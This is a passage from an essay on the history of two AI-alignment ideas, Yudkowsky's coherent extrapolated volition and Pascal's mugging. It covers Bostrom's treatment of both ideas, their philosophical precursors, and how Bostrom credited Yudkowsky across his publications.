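A minority's ability to block anything would also depend on how the AI classed the question. Yudkowsky required less agreement for a "don't do that" than for a "do this". Preventing cruelty to animals looks like the first kind, and giving animals a share of the future looks like the second.

### Out of date in two days

The 2004 paper opens with a joke that the text should stay current until late June, when Yudkowsky planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added, "Actually, it took two days."

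Yudkowsky realised that he had confused two jobs. One was an "initial dynamic", a process for finding out what humanity thinks should happen next, which would then be replaced by the answer. The other was a "Nice Place to Live", a world in which the AI would set a few background rules until humanity grew up. His rules about how much agreement the AI needs, including the one that favoured "no" over "yes", suited the second job better. In an initial dynamic they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design, since people who have to compromise on everything can hardly agree to stop compromising. He kept the old rules in the paper and put the correction after them, so a reader who stops early will miss it. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

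The name also changed. Yudkowsky (2004) used the earlier one in *Collective Volition*, an SL4 message of 12 June that tried to clear up a misunderstanding. A subscriber had assumed that the AI would treat humanity's volition as data about what people want and then find a way to provide it. Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to satisfy people's wishes would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He wanted the AI's own decision-making to approximate what an improved humankind would decide, which might include replacing the AI. He preferred "decide" to "want" partly because people don't maximize expected utility, so they have no tidy list of wants to copy.

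Hibbard was still calling it "collective volition" in December 2005. The copy of the proposal on MIRI's website uses "coherent" throughout, although it is labeled as current in May 2004. Somebody probably replaced the word later, so that copy can't show when the name changed. "Coherent" fits the proposal better, since "collective" suggests adding up everybody's wishes. But it has also caused confusion, and Yudkowsky later explained that it doesn't mean people's wishes are coherent, but that the AI should act only on the parts that are.

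### What Bostrom and the philosophers already had

A year before Yudkowsky's paper, Bostrom suggested in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that people unsure how to evaluate possible outcomes could ask a superintelligence to estimate how they would judge those outcomes if they had thought about them for a very long time, with more memory and better intelligence. This covers most of Yudkowsky's "knew more" and "thought faster". Bostrom also suggested that the superintelligence could help people find the real intention behind a request they might have worded badly, which is the problem of Fred's box.

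Bostrom cites nobody for this passage in his 2003 paper, though the paper cites Yudkowsky on two other subjects. Yudkowsky's paper doesn't mention Bostrom. Yudkowsky traced his interest in such ideas to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997). He was reading Bostrom by June 2004, because his SL4 message alludes to a recent paper of Bostrom's on a different point. He may therefore have taken something from the 2003 paper, but he could have reached the same idea without it. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had already wanted the AI to treat its stated goal as a possibly inaccurate description of the right one.

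Philosophers had been asking versions of the question for over a century. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick discussed defining a person's good as what he would desire if he could foresee and vividly imagine all the consequences. In 1952 Roderick Firth argued that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer who was impartial, consistent and aware of all the relevant facts would approve of it.

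Peter Railton's 1986 version is the closest to Fred's story, differing mainly in that it has no diamond. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines an ideal adviser, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

These philosophers were trying to explain what words such as "good" and "right" mean, whereas Yudkowsky was trying to tell a machine what to do. His supporters have since separated the two projects on Arbital, a reference site he helped to start. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* covers the meaning of "right", and a different entry covers the proposal for an AI.

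The idea of consulting better-informed versions of ourselves was not new in 2004, but Yudkowsky made specific additions to it. Bostrom's machine needed a friendly top goal before anyone could safely ask it what such versions of us would want, whereas Yudkowsky made the answer to that question the goal. Railton imagined improving one person to find out what was good for that person, while Yudkowsky imagined improving everyone in one another's company and had the AI hold back where they disagreed. He also let the procedure replace itself, which ideal observer theories do not provide for.

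### Chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom gives the proposal a long section in his 2014 book. He names Yudkowsky in the main text, quotes the whole definition and cites the 2004 paper in a note, so the credit counts as "named in the text". He calls the definition a "rather poetic prescription" and makes clear that Yudkowsky meant it as a preliminary sketch. He also cites academic precursors that Yudkowsky had left out, namely Sidgwick, Railton and David Lewis, but doesn't mention his own 2003 passage among them.

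Yudkowsky had given seven reasons for his approach. Bostrom treats three of them as versions of one point, that nobody can write down an explicit set of rules without unintended consequences. He keeps the other four under nearly the same headings:

- the AI should leave room for moral progress
- the programmers should not take over humanity's future
- people should have no motive to fight over the AI's starting design
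- humanity should remain in charge of its own destiny

Bostrom changes the illustration for the third of these. Yudkowsky had imagined al-Qaeda programmers clever enough to build a Friendly AI and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position. He wouldn't listen if they told him to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that would rescue anyone from a fundamental error, and they must follow it too. Yudkowsky concluded that the advice would be to extrapolate everyone's volition.

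In Bostrom's version, a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association both accept the proposal because each is sure that people who knew more would come round to his or her view. This is easier to follow, but it differs from Yudkowsky's reason, which is that the programmers may be wrong. The pair's confidence could fade quickly if either began to doubt the result. Bostrom notes that believers who value faith above reason might not agree, and that a selfish group could still gain by keeping others out of the extrapolation.

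Bostrom's book also keeps the original version of a rule that Yudkowsky had demoted. It quotes him as saying that the initial dynamic "should be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Two days later, Yudkowsky added a correction shortly after that sentence, saying that such rules might not belong in the initial dynamic.

### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

Bostrom places the proposal in a class that he calls *indirect normativity*. The programmers describe a condition that the right goal would satisfy and let the superintelligence find out what satisfies it, instead of stating the goal themselves. The term is older than the book. *Indirect normativity*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, lists an April 2012 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the term in its title. Christiano credited the phrase to Bostrom.

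Bostrom favours specifying an AI's values indirectly mainly because experts disagree about ethics. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 25.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards ethics based on duties, 23.6 per cent on consequences, and 18.2 per cent on virtues. No theory had a majority, so most philosophers must be wrong, and a programmer who picked one theory would probably be wrong too.

Coherent extrapolated volition is Bostrom's main example, but he also gives two others. Under *moral rightness*, the AI's goal is to do whatever is morally right, using its superior intelligence to work out what that is. This avoids the questions of whose wishes count and how much agreement is enough. It would also protect the world if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be wicked. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of "morally right". If there are no moral truths, Bostrom suggests that the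 AI could fall back on coherent extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

The more serious danger is that the AI might succeed in doing what is right. If the right act is always the one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert everything it could reach into whatever generates pleasure most efficiently. Human brains probably aren't the most efficient way to generate pleasure, so it might convert them too.

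Under *moral permissibility*, the AI chooses the morally permitted act that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would prefer. This leaves people more room if morality only forbids certain things, but none if it permits only the best act. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and devote the other hundred billion or so galaxies to pleasure, which would reduce the total pleasure by about a hundred-billionth. He admits that this preference means he doesn't put morality above everything else.

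He also considers instructing the AI to do the "nicest" thing, and finds that this works only if the AI understands what the programmers mean by "nice". Their meaning depends on what they would have wanted in better circumstances, so the instruction is very similar to Yudkowsky's proposal.

By 2014, coherent extrapolated volition had gone from a plan for one particular AI to an option in Bostrom's survey. It remained the leading option, since moral permissibility includes it and moral rightness may fall back on it. The survey also made the idea easier to discuss. Yudkowsky had written as someone who might have to build the AI, at an institute he expected to lead the way, and Hibbard reasonably doubted that such a small group would get there first. Bostrom's readers could weigh the idea without believing anything about the Singularity Institute. However, Bostrom did not recommend it as a design,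 and he turned the Last Judge into a general question about whether humans should approve an AI's plans, crediting Yudkowsky in a note.

Later writers often start from Bostrom's book. *time to think about asi constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes coherent extrapolated volition among earlier attempts to say how people should direct a superintelligence. It draws on Bostrom's discussion but credits Yudkowsky with the proposal.

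### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky stopped treating the proposal as the plan for a first AI, but he did not scrap it in 2005. His reference entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in August 2023, describes it as something to do with an extremely advanced AI "if you're extremely confident of your ability to align it on complicated targets". The AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, knew themselves perfectly, and had more self-control, to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

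He thinks it is far too difficult for a first attempt. The programmers would have to teach a machine what it means to extrapolate a person, and the machine would have to act on this across the whole future without anybody correcting it. He would rather begin with an AI that performs some limited task and removes the immediate danger. People could agree in advance to attempt coherent extrapolated volition next.

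Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in a long June 2022 post about why he expected disaster. He described two approaches to building a safe AI. The first is to make it want exactly what humanity's extrapolated volition wants, so that nobody would ever need to stop it. The second is to make it accept correction even though its goals are not quite right. He thought both were unworkable with current methods, especially the first, which he had proposed himself in 2004.

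## Pascal's mugging

An AI with the right goal could still behave disastrously if it weighed possible outcomes in the wrong way. Yudkowsky described one way this might happen in *Pascal's Mugging*, posted on Overcoming Bias on 19 October 2007, in which an agent that maximizes expected utility seems obliged to pay a stranger who is almost certainly lying. Bostrom retold the puzzle under the same title in a philosophy journal less than two years later.

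### From infinite rewards to finite ones

The name comes from Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because a chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. A common reply is that many gods are possible, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and that their infinite rewards cancel out.

Bostrom discussed the infinite version of the problem nine years before Yudkowsky's post. In *Infinite utility*, posted to the Extropians list in December 1998, Bostrom (1998) pointed out that every action has some chance of leading to eternal bliss. For anyone who values future happiness as much as present happiness, every action therefore has infinite expected utility, and expected utility can't rank them. Yet he would definitely prefer a 50 per cent chance of heaven to a 1 per cent chance.

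In the same discussion Bostrom considered a repair that ranks actions by their chance of infinite good minus their chance of infinite harm, and uses ordinary expected utility only to break ties. Under this rule, an action with a 1.5 per cent chance of infinite good and a 0.2 per cent chance of infinite harm scores 1.3. It beats an action with chances of 2 and 1 per cent, which scores 1, even if the lower-scoring action would also cure every disease on Earth.

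So the repair lets a slightly better chance of an infinite reward override every finite good. Bostrom called this problem fanaticism in *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011), which he had circulated in drafts since 2003. Yudkowsky's post showed that something similar can happen when every reward is finite.

### A threat against 3^^^^3 people

In Yudkowsky's story, someone demands five dollars and threatens to otherwise use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

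The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means raising to a power, and each further arrow means repeating the operation before it:

3^3 = 27

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3)

The last of these is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with more than 7.6 trillion layers. Writing it out in full would take far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the known universe. The number in the threat is incomparably larger. It has four arrows, although people who discuss the post often write only three.

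Yudkowsky assumed an agent that assigns probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of the principle that simpler explanations are likelier. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and measures its complexity by the length of the shortest program that would do the job. Before any evidence comes in, every additional bit of length halves the probability:

P(hypothesis) ≈ 2^(−length in bits)

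A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify therefore has a prior probability of about one in a million. The mugger's story would take many more bits, since a program for it has to describe an outer universe, a computer there that can simulate ours, and somebody who can intervene in ours. Yudkowsky accepted that its probability would be tiny.

However, the program's length doesn't limit the size of the numbers it can produce. Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a probability of about 10^−301. Computing 3^^^^3 instead of a small number of victims requires only a few more instructions, so the probability falls slightly while the number of victims increases enormously. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by 10^−301 still leaves practically 3^^^^3.

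Yudkowsky explained this better in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), using smaller numbers. If the mugger offered to save a googol lives (10^100), a story more than 332 bits long would be improbable enough to offset the size of the offer, because 2^−332 is about 10^−100. If he offered to save a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the story would need to be more than a googol bits long, but a single short sentence can define a googolplex.

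### Why Yudkowsky worried about an AI

Like most people, Yudkowsky would refuse the mugger, and he said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. But he couldn't state the rule behind his refusal, so he couldn't program it into an AI. Nothing in Solomonoff induction or expected utility would make an AI dismiss the threat. If someone tried the mugging on it, even as a joke, the tiny probability of 3^^^^3 deaths would outweigh the whole Earth.

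He considered assigning lower probability to hypotheses that require a lot of computing time or memory. This would protect the AI from the mugger, but it would also favour the belief that the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies.

Yudkowsky reported discussing a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006. They found no satisfactory answer, so he invited any analytic philosophers who read the blog to try.

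Bostrom linked to *Infinite Ethics* in the comments and joined a discussion of a proposal by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, to give less moral weight to people who take more information to specify and locate. The aim was to keep the total value at stake from ever outgrowing the probability. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then make himself more valuable by putting a giant arrow in orbit that pointed at him, and Dai admitted that this was a serious difficulty. Bostrom objected that if a simple universe contained just two similar people, each should have full moral weight, not half.

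People at Oxford could therefore see the post from the start. Bostrom's 2009 footnote correctly places the coinage on Overcoming Bias, but people often say that Yudkowsky coined the term on LessWrong, which didn't open until 2009. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* gives the correct date but the wrong site, and Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* places the coinage "on the Less Wrong forums".

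### Ten livres for a thousand quadrillion days

Bostrom (2009) turned the puzzle into a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, in the journal *Analysis*. A mugger demands Pascal's wallet but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring back double the money tomorrow, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word.

The mugger offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times the 10 in Pascal's wallet. If the chance that the mugger would pay were still 1 in 1,000, Pascal could expect 20 livres for his 10. But Pascal says he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than one of 100, and doubts the mugger has that much money.

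The mugger then changes his story and claims that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can magically provide any finite amount of money or utility. Someone with such powers could deliver a huge reward as easily as a small one, so Pascal loses his reason for doubting the larger promise more than the smaller one.

Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion (10^15). The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has them and will also keep any promise he makes tonight, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger names a reward only after Pascal has given this figure.

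They agree that the 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which they call 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair:

10^16 × 10^−16 − 1 = 0

The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 99

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Bostrom rules out the usual ways to avoid the conclusion. His Pascal says that his utility has no upper limit, that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and that he does not mind risk or delay. When Pascal begins to worry about the paradoxes of infinity, the mugger assures him that his own powers are finite.

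The trick depends on getting Pascal to estimate the probability before he hears the reward. If there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep every promise, the chance that he will keep any particular one is at least as high. Pascal has therefore set a minimum probability for all rewards, and if that minimum is above zero, a large enough reward makes the deal worth taking in expectation. He would have been safer judging each promise as he heard it, as he did with the 20,000 livres.

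### Is it the same problem?

| | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Bostrom, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's claim | He will kill 3^^^^3 people unless paid | He will give Pascal 10^18 happy days if paid |
| Source of the probability | The length of the shortest program | Pascal's own estimate, given before the reward |
| Who is in danger of paying | An AI that follows its code | A man who trusts his arithmetic |
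| Response | Yudkowsky refuses but can't justify it | Pascal pays |

Yudkowsky complained in *Pascal's Muggle* that the reward in Bostrom's version, 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) days, was too small to show the problem. He was willing to put the probability that a random person has such powers below one in 10^18. A hypothesis only 60 bits long has a prior probability of about one in 10^18 (2^60 ≈ 1.15 × 10^18), and the mugger's story is surely longer. In Yudkowsky's terms, Bostrom's Pascal overestimates the probability that the mugger can deliver.

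The complaint is correct about Solomonoff induction, but Bostrom wasn't using it. His Pascal estimates a probability of one in 10 quadrillion by ordinary judgment, and the mugger could have offered a bigger reward if Pascal had given a smaller probability. Bostrom showed that the problem doesn't depend on a particular theory of where probabilities come from and can affect anyone with unbounded utility who commits to a fixed probability above zero.

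Bostrom's dialogue makes a weaker case than Yudkowsky's example that the mugging would work. Pascal could assign a lower probability to each new promise, and Bostrom gives no argument that this would be irrational. Yudkowsky's AI can't do that, because its rule for assigning probabilities is part of its code, and the rule doesn't lower them fast enough as the promises grow.

In both versions, multiplying probability by unlimited value lets remote possibilities dominate a decision. Yudkowsky wanted to know what to change in the design of a reasoning machine. Bostrom's dialogue gives no sign of a connection to AI, and it leaves philosophers to find the mistake in an apparently sound piece of human reasoning.

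Replacing the threat with a promise makes little difference to the arithmetic, but it makes the mugger less sinister. Yudkowsky seems to have got used to Bostrom's change. In 2013 he recalled that his original mugger had offered to save 3^^^^3 people, as a kind of whim, although in the 2007 post the man threatens to kill them.

### What the footnote credits

Bostrom's article has no reference list and only one note. In it, he first remarks that related scenarios have recently been "discussed informally among various people". He then says that Yudkowsky "named the problem" in a post on Overcoming Bias, gives the post's address, and thanks two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and Rebecca Roache, for comments.

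This is "named in a note" on the four grades of credit. It is generous in one respect, because Yudkowsky is the only author the article cites. Bostrom also kept Yudkowsky's title. However, in the note he credits Yudkowsky only with the name and attributes the puzzle to unnamed people. A reader who didn't follow the link might think that Oxford philosophers had been discussing the problem and Yudkowsky had just named it.

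The 2007 post contains the stranger, the tiny payment, the vast but finite stakes, and the argument that the threat's probability doesn't shrink as fast as the stakes grow. "Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem" would have been as short and more accurate.

Bostrom's wording is partly excusable. Yudkowsky had reported discussing a variant with three other people, so "various people" may fairly describe how the idea developed. Bostrom had also been writing about Pascal's wager and expected utility since 1998, and he may have heard similar finite examples in Oxford that nobody wrote down. He doesn't mention his own earlier work in the note either.

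### Replies to the mugger

Some commenters on the 2007 post thought the possible gains and losses would cancel out. Tom McCabe pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might conceivably save or doom a vast number of people, but nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. Likewise, the mugger might kill his victims *because* somebody paid him.

Nick Tarleton replied that the mugger's statement is at least weak evidence for his claim. Yudkowsky added that an AI would calculate the two probabilities without trying to make them equal. If they differed by even one part in a googolplex, the difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 would outweigh every ordinary consideration. The cancellation has to be exact, and nobody explained why it would be.

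#### Bounded utility

Another reply is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose Pascal's utility could never exceed a million happy days. At his odds, the best reward the mugger could offer would be worth at most

10^6 × 10^−16 = 10^−10 Utils

That is less than ten microseconds of happiness, so he should keep his wallet.

The idea of capping the value of large payoffs is much older than Pascal's mugging. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer applied it to the St Petersburg game, in which a casino doubles the prize each time a tossed coin fails to land heads. Each possible prize is twice the previous one and half as likely, so the expected winnings are infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Cramer suggested treating all sums above 2^24 coins, about 17 million, as equally valuable.

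In the comments, Neel Krishnaswami argued from the St Petersburg game that utility must be bounded. Yudkowsky replied that the game does not require a bound, because a real casino has limited money. That reply does not apply to the mugger, who claims to have no such limit. Krishnaswami later cited a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that someone with unbounded utility who considers infinitely many possible states of the world will accept a set of bets that is certain to leave him worse off.

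De Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved a more general result two months after the post, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its evidence. The probabilities may shrink as the hypotheses become more complex, but no faster than some computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every action is undefined.

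A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first hypothesis has probability 1/2 and a reward of 3, the second has probability 1/4 and a reward of 9, and so on, with the probability halving and the reward tripling each time. The contributions to expected utility are

1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + …

The expected utility sum grows without limit. If there are also hypotheses with equally vast harms, the sum has no definite value, because the total depends on the order in which the agent adds the terms. In de Blanc's proof, the rewards can grow faster than any computable function, so no computable rate of decrease in the probabilities can make the sum converge.

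This problem arises even without a mugger, since the agent would be unable to evaluate ordinary actions such as having breakfast. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that this was the more serious problem and that he had failed to make it clear in his original post.

A bound makes the sum converge, but once the total is close to the limit, saving another billion lives adds almost nothing. It is hard to explain why people who could still be saved should matter less because many others already exist. The size of the bound also matters, since Bostrom's mugger can still get the wallet if the limit is 10^20 happy days.

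#### Hanson's leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested in the comments that the mistake might be in the probability that one person could affect so many others. He thought it promising to assume that situations in which huge numbers of people get hurt have little to do with what a random person claims he can do. Yudkowsky first took this for an arbitrary rule, then saw the reasoning behind it. If 3^^^^3 people exist, very few of them can have sole control over the lives of the others, so a person should think it extremely unlikely that he is one of those few.

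In its simplest form, the chance of being solely responsible for N people is at most about 1 in N. The expected number of lives at stake is then

N × 1/N = 1

before allowing for the likelihood that the mugger is a liar. He gains nothing by naming a bigger number, since each extra arrow reduces the probability as much as it raises the stakes. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits Hanson with the proposal, and Yudkowsky, who called it the "leverage penalty", names him too.

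The penalty fits Yudkowsky's version better than Bostrom's. Bostrom's mugger offers the happy days to Pascal himself, so there is no large group of affected people to which Pascal would more probably belong. To apply the penalty, Pascal would have to count days instead of people and ask how likely today is to be the one day in 10^18 on which all the others depend. In 2013 Yudkowsky extended the reasoning from people to points in any network of causes, which would allow Pascal to count days.

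Commenters noticed that the penalty doesn't follow from Solomonoff induction. A short program can describe a universe with one mugger, one person being mugged and 3^^^^3 hostages, so the agent's designers would have to add the penalty deliberately. Someone also asked about a mugger who threatens to create an even larger number of suffering pigs. If a person never expected to be a pig, it is less clear why the number of pigs should make his position improbable.

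Yudkowsky's main objection in *Pascal's Muggle* was that the penalty can make a person impossible to persuade. His mugger tears open the sky to prove that he can save a googolplex lives, and his listener still refuses because the starting probability was one in a googolplex. Overcoming a probability that low would take more than 10^100 bits of evidence. Human eyes send the brain perhaps a million bits a second, so collecting it would take more than 10^94 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

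The same problem would arise in physics. If a physicist found simple equations that perfectly fitted all the telescope data on dark energy, but also implied that humanity's descendants could number a googolplex, anyone who applied the leverage penalty would have to reject the equations, however good the data were. Yudkowsky thought further reasoning might soften this result. He found the leverage penalty unsatisfying, but saw no better starting point than combining it with the complexity penalty.

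### Fanatics, the timid and the reckless

Oxford philosophers later took up the general question of how much weight to give tiny probabilities of enormous value. Most of this work does not use the mugging scenario, and much of it came from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre that opened at the university in 2018.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead, a former FHI researcher, and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This seems an excellent trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is

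0.999^50,000 ≈ 2 × 10^−22

The holder will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity. Under a reckless theory, any certain good is worth giving up for a minute chance of something sufficiently enormous. Under a timid theory, a vast improvement in the prize is sometimes not worth a tiny increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

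Bostrom's Pascal is reckless in this sense, and a person with bounded utility is timid. The paradox makes it harder to believe that the only fault lies in combining expected utility with unbounded values, as the mugging alone might suggest. A sensible person could drop one or the other, but every alternative has problems too.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless option in *In Defence of Fanaticism*. He uses "fanaticism", Bostrom's word from the infinite case, for the view that, however small the probability and however good the certain alternative, some finite reward makes the gamble better. In his example, a donor can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research that has a minuscule chance of letting minds live blissfully on exotic computers in the far future.

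Wilkinson knows that choosing the physics charity looks absurd, but argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger consequences. For example, if the value of additional happy lives diminishes as the total grows, a donor today can't decide between the charities without knowing how many happy lives there have already been. She might therefore have to consult experts on ancient Egypt before donating. Most people would agree with Wilkinson that the number of past happy lives is irrelevant to her choice, though not everyone will find this consequence worse than paying the mugger.

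Philosophers who discuss the general question usually call it fanaticism or recklessness, and they use the mugging as a familiar extreme case. When they build directly on the story, they tend to use Bostrom's version. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), for instance, continues the dialogue, with a friend advising Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill face the problem in a practical form in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that the effects of people's actions on the distant future matter most when choosing what to do now. One of their illustrative estimates is that a billion dollars of careful spending on AI safety would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. If the future contains 10^24 people, the expected gain is

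10^24 × 10^−5 = 10^19 lives

or a trillion for every 100 dollars. But a single donor's 100 dollars would account for only about one chance in a trillion of making the difference.

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the more plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply partly that the alternatives have serious problems of their own, and partly that the probabilities are less extreme when a whole society decides how to spend its money.

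### Yudkowsky's regret

By 2013 people were using "Pascal's mugging" for almost any request for money that mentioned enormous stakes, including requests to support work on AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote that this was "enough to make me regret having ever invented the term". He thought Pascal's wager and the mugging were suspect because of their tiny probabilities rather than their high stakes, and he had already complained in 2009 about people who rejected arguments just because the stakes resembled those in the wager.

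He also argued that AI risk involves much smaller numbers than the mugging does. Suppose the reachable universe could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived on Earth. By his rough calculation, the leverage penalty puts the probability of being one of those people at about 10^−68. Overcoming that penalty takes only 226 bits of evidence, which a person can easily collect by looking around, but no one could collect enough to overcome a penalty of one in a googolplex.

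That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a large future is automatically implausible, but it doesn't fully answer a critic who accepts the size of the future and doubts that his own donation will affect it. For the donor in Greaves and MacAskill's example, the chance is still one in a trillion. Bostrom's Pascal pays at odds only 10,000 times longer, and his reward of 10^18 happy days is small beside a future of 10^24 people. Whether or not Bostrom intended it, his numbers made the mugging look much more like an appeal for an existential-risk charity than Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 victims did.

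Yudkowsky replied to this critic that any large project is made up of small contributions. A single vote rarely decides an election and a single dollar rarely decides a research programme, but neither voting nor funding research is a mugging if the project as a whole has a reasonable chance of success. He thought that people working on AI risk should expect to find opportunities with moderate probabilities of success and didn't need to pursue those with tiny ones. Someone who thinks that all AI safety work combined has almost no chance of helping could still reasonably apply his term to it.

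## Patterns of credit and what explains them

In each publication below, Bostrom and his colleagues used at least one of the five ideas and cited Yudkowsky for something. A dash means the idea plays no real part in the text or nobody had named it yet.

| Text | Friendly AI | AI-box experiment | Paperclip maximizer | Coherent extrapolated volition | Pascal's mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Existential Risks*, 2002 | Named in a note | — | — | — | — |
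| *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2003 | Named in a note | Named in a note | Cited only for another point | — | — |
| *Pascal's Mugging*, 2009 | — | — | — | — | Named in a note |
| The oracle paper, 2012 | Named in the text | Named in the text | Named in the text | — | — |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Term mostly dropped | Named in a note | Cited only for another point | Named in the text | — |

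The lowest grade, "not named", doesn't appear. The grades also depend partly on house style. The oracle paper's journal prints surnames in the body of an article, which may explain the higher grades in 2012 as much as the authors' choices do.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) cites Yudkowsky twice, both times for version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI*. Version 1.0 replaced that draft within about two months, so Bostrom had probably read the draft soon after it appeared. He also thanked Brian Atkins, who had founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, for comments. *Existential Risks* isn't strictly an Oxford paper, since Bostrom was at Yale when it appeared, as a note in Oxford's online repository confirms.

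One of these citations follows Bostrom's 2002 example of a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, the closest example in his earlier writing to the paperclip maximizer. In the next sentence, he recommends Yudkowsky's draft for "further analysis". His paperclip example, published a year later, has no accompanying reference to Yudkowsky.

Credit for the paperclips then improved in 2012 and got worse again in 2014. The oracle paper's reference list has six works by Yudkowsky, more than by anyone except Bostrom (eight). One of the six is a 2009 LessWrong wiki page called "Paperclip maximiser". None of the paper's notes cites Yudkowsky, so the citation must be in the main text. Bostrom therefore put his name to an article that refers readers to Yudkowsky for the paperclips.

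This is less of a concession than it seems. People often cite a reference page because it explains an idea conveniently, not to credit its author with the idea. Bostrom was the last of three authors and may not have chosen the citation. Readers who followed it would also have found that LessWrong's page credited Bostrom.

The bibliography of *Superintelligence* includes more than half a dozen works by Yudkowsky, from *Creating Friendly AI* to a 2013 report on the economics of an intelligence explosion. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky and several dozen other people for discussions that helped clarify his thinking. They include Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who had both worked with the Singularity Institute. Bostrom gives no source for the paperclip example. He writes that he tried to be fairly careful about citations but had absorbed too many influences to document them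 all.

Toby Ord, one of FHI's first researchers, published *The Precipice* in 2020. He puts the chance that "unaligned" AI will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, his highest estimate for any single risk. But he argues mostly from how current systems learn and relies little on any of the five ideas, so the book has little crediting to assess. He certainly knew of the ideas, since Bostrom thanked him for comments on both the mugging dialogue and the oracle paper. By 2020 "alignment" had replaced "Friendly AI", and an Oxford author could explain the danger to general readers without using any of Yudkowsky's coinages.

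### Were web pages and list posts too informal to cite?

Bostrom readily cited web pages, though scholars in the early 2000s often hesitated to. Because most of Yudkowsky's work was on the web, that hesitation could explain poor credit in general, but not in Bostrom's papers. Of the 104 references in his 2002 paper, 42 include a web address. Some of those are journal articles that were also online, but others are working papers, a list of frequently asked questions about transhumanism, and essays on personal sites. In his 2003 paper, 7 of the 10 references have a web address. Two of the 10 are by Yudkowsky and two are by Bostrom himself. *Analysis*, a traditional philosophy journal, printed the address of a blog post in 2009.

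Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued about the morality of superintelligence on the Extropians mailing list since 1998, but the 2002, 2003 and 2012 papers include no list posts in their references. The paperclip example fits this pattern, because its earliest known text is a list post.

Yudkowsky announced the AI-box experiment on the same list, but he also wrote a web page about it with a title and an address, and Bostrom cited that page. The paperclip machine had no page or name in March 2003. It had both by 2009, and the oracle paper cited the page. So Yudkowsky tended to get credit for an idea once he had made something that a scholar could put in a reference list.

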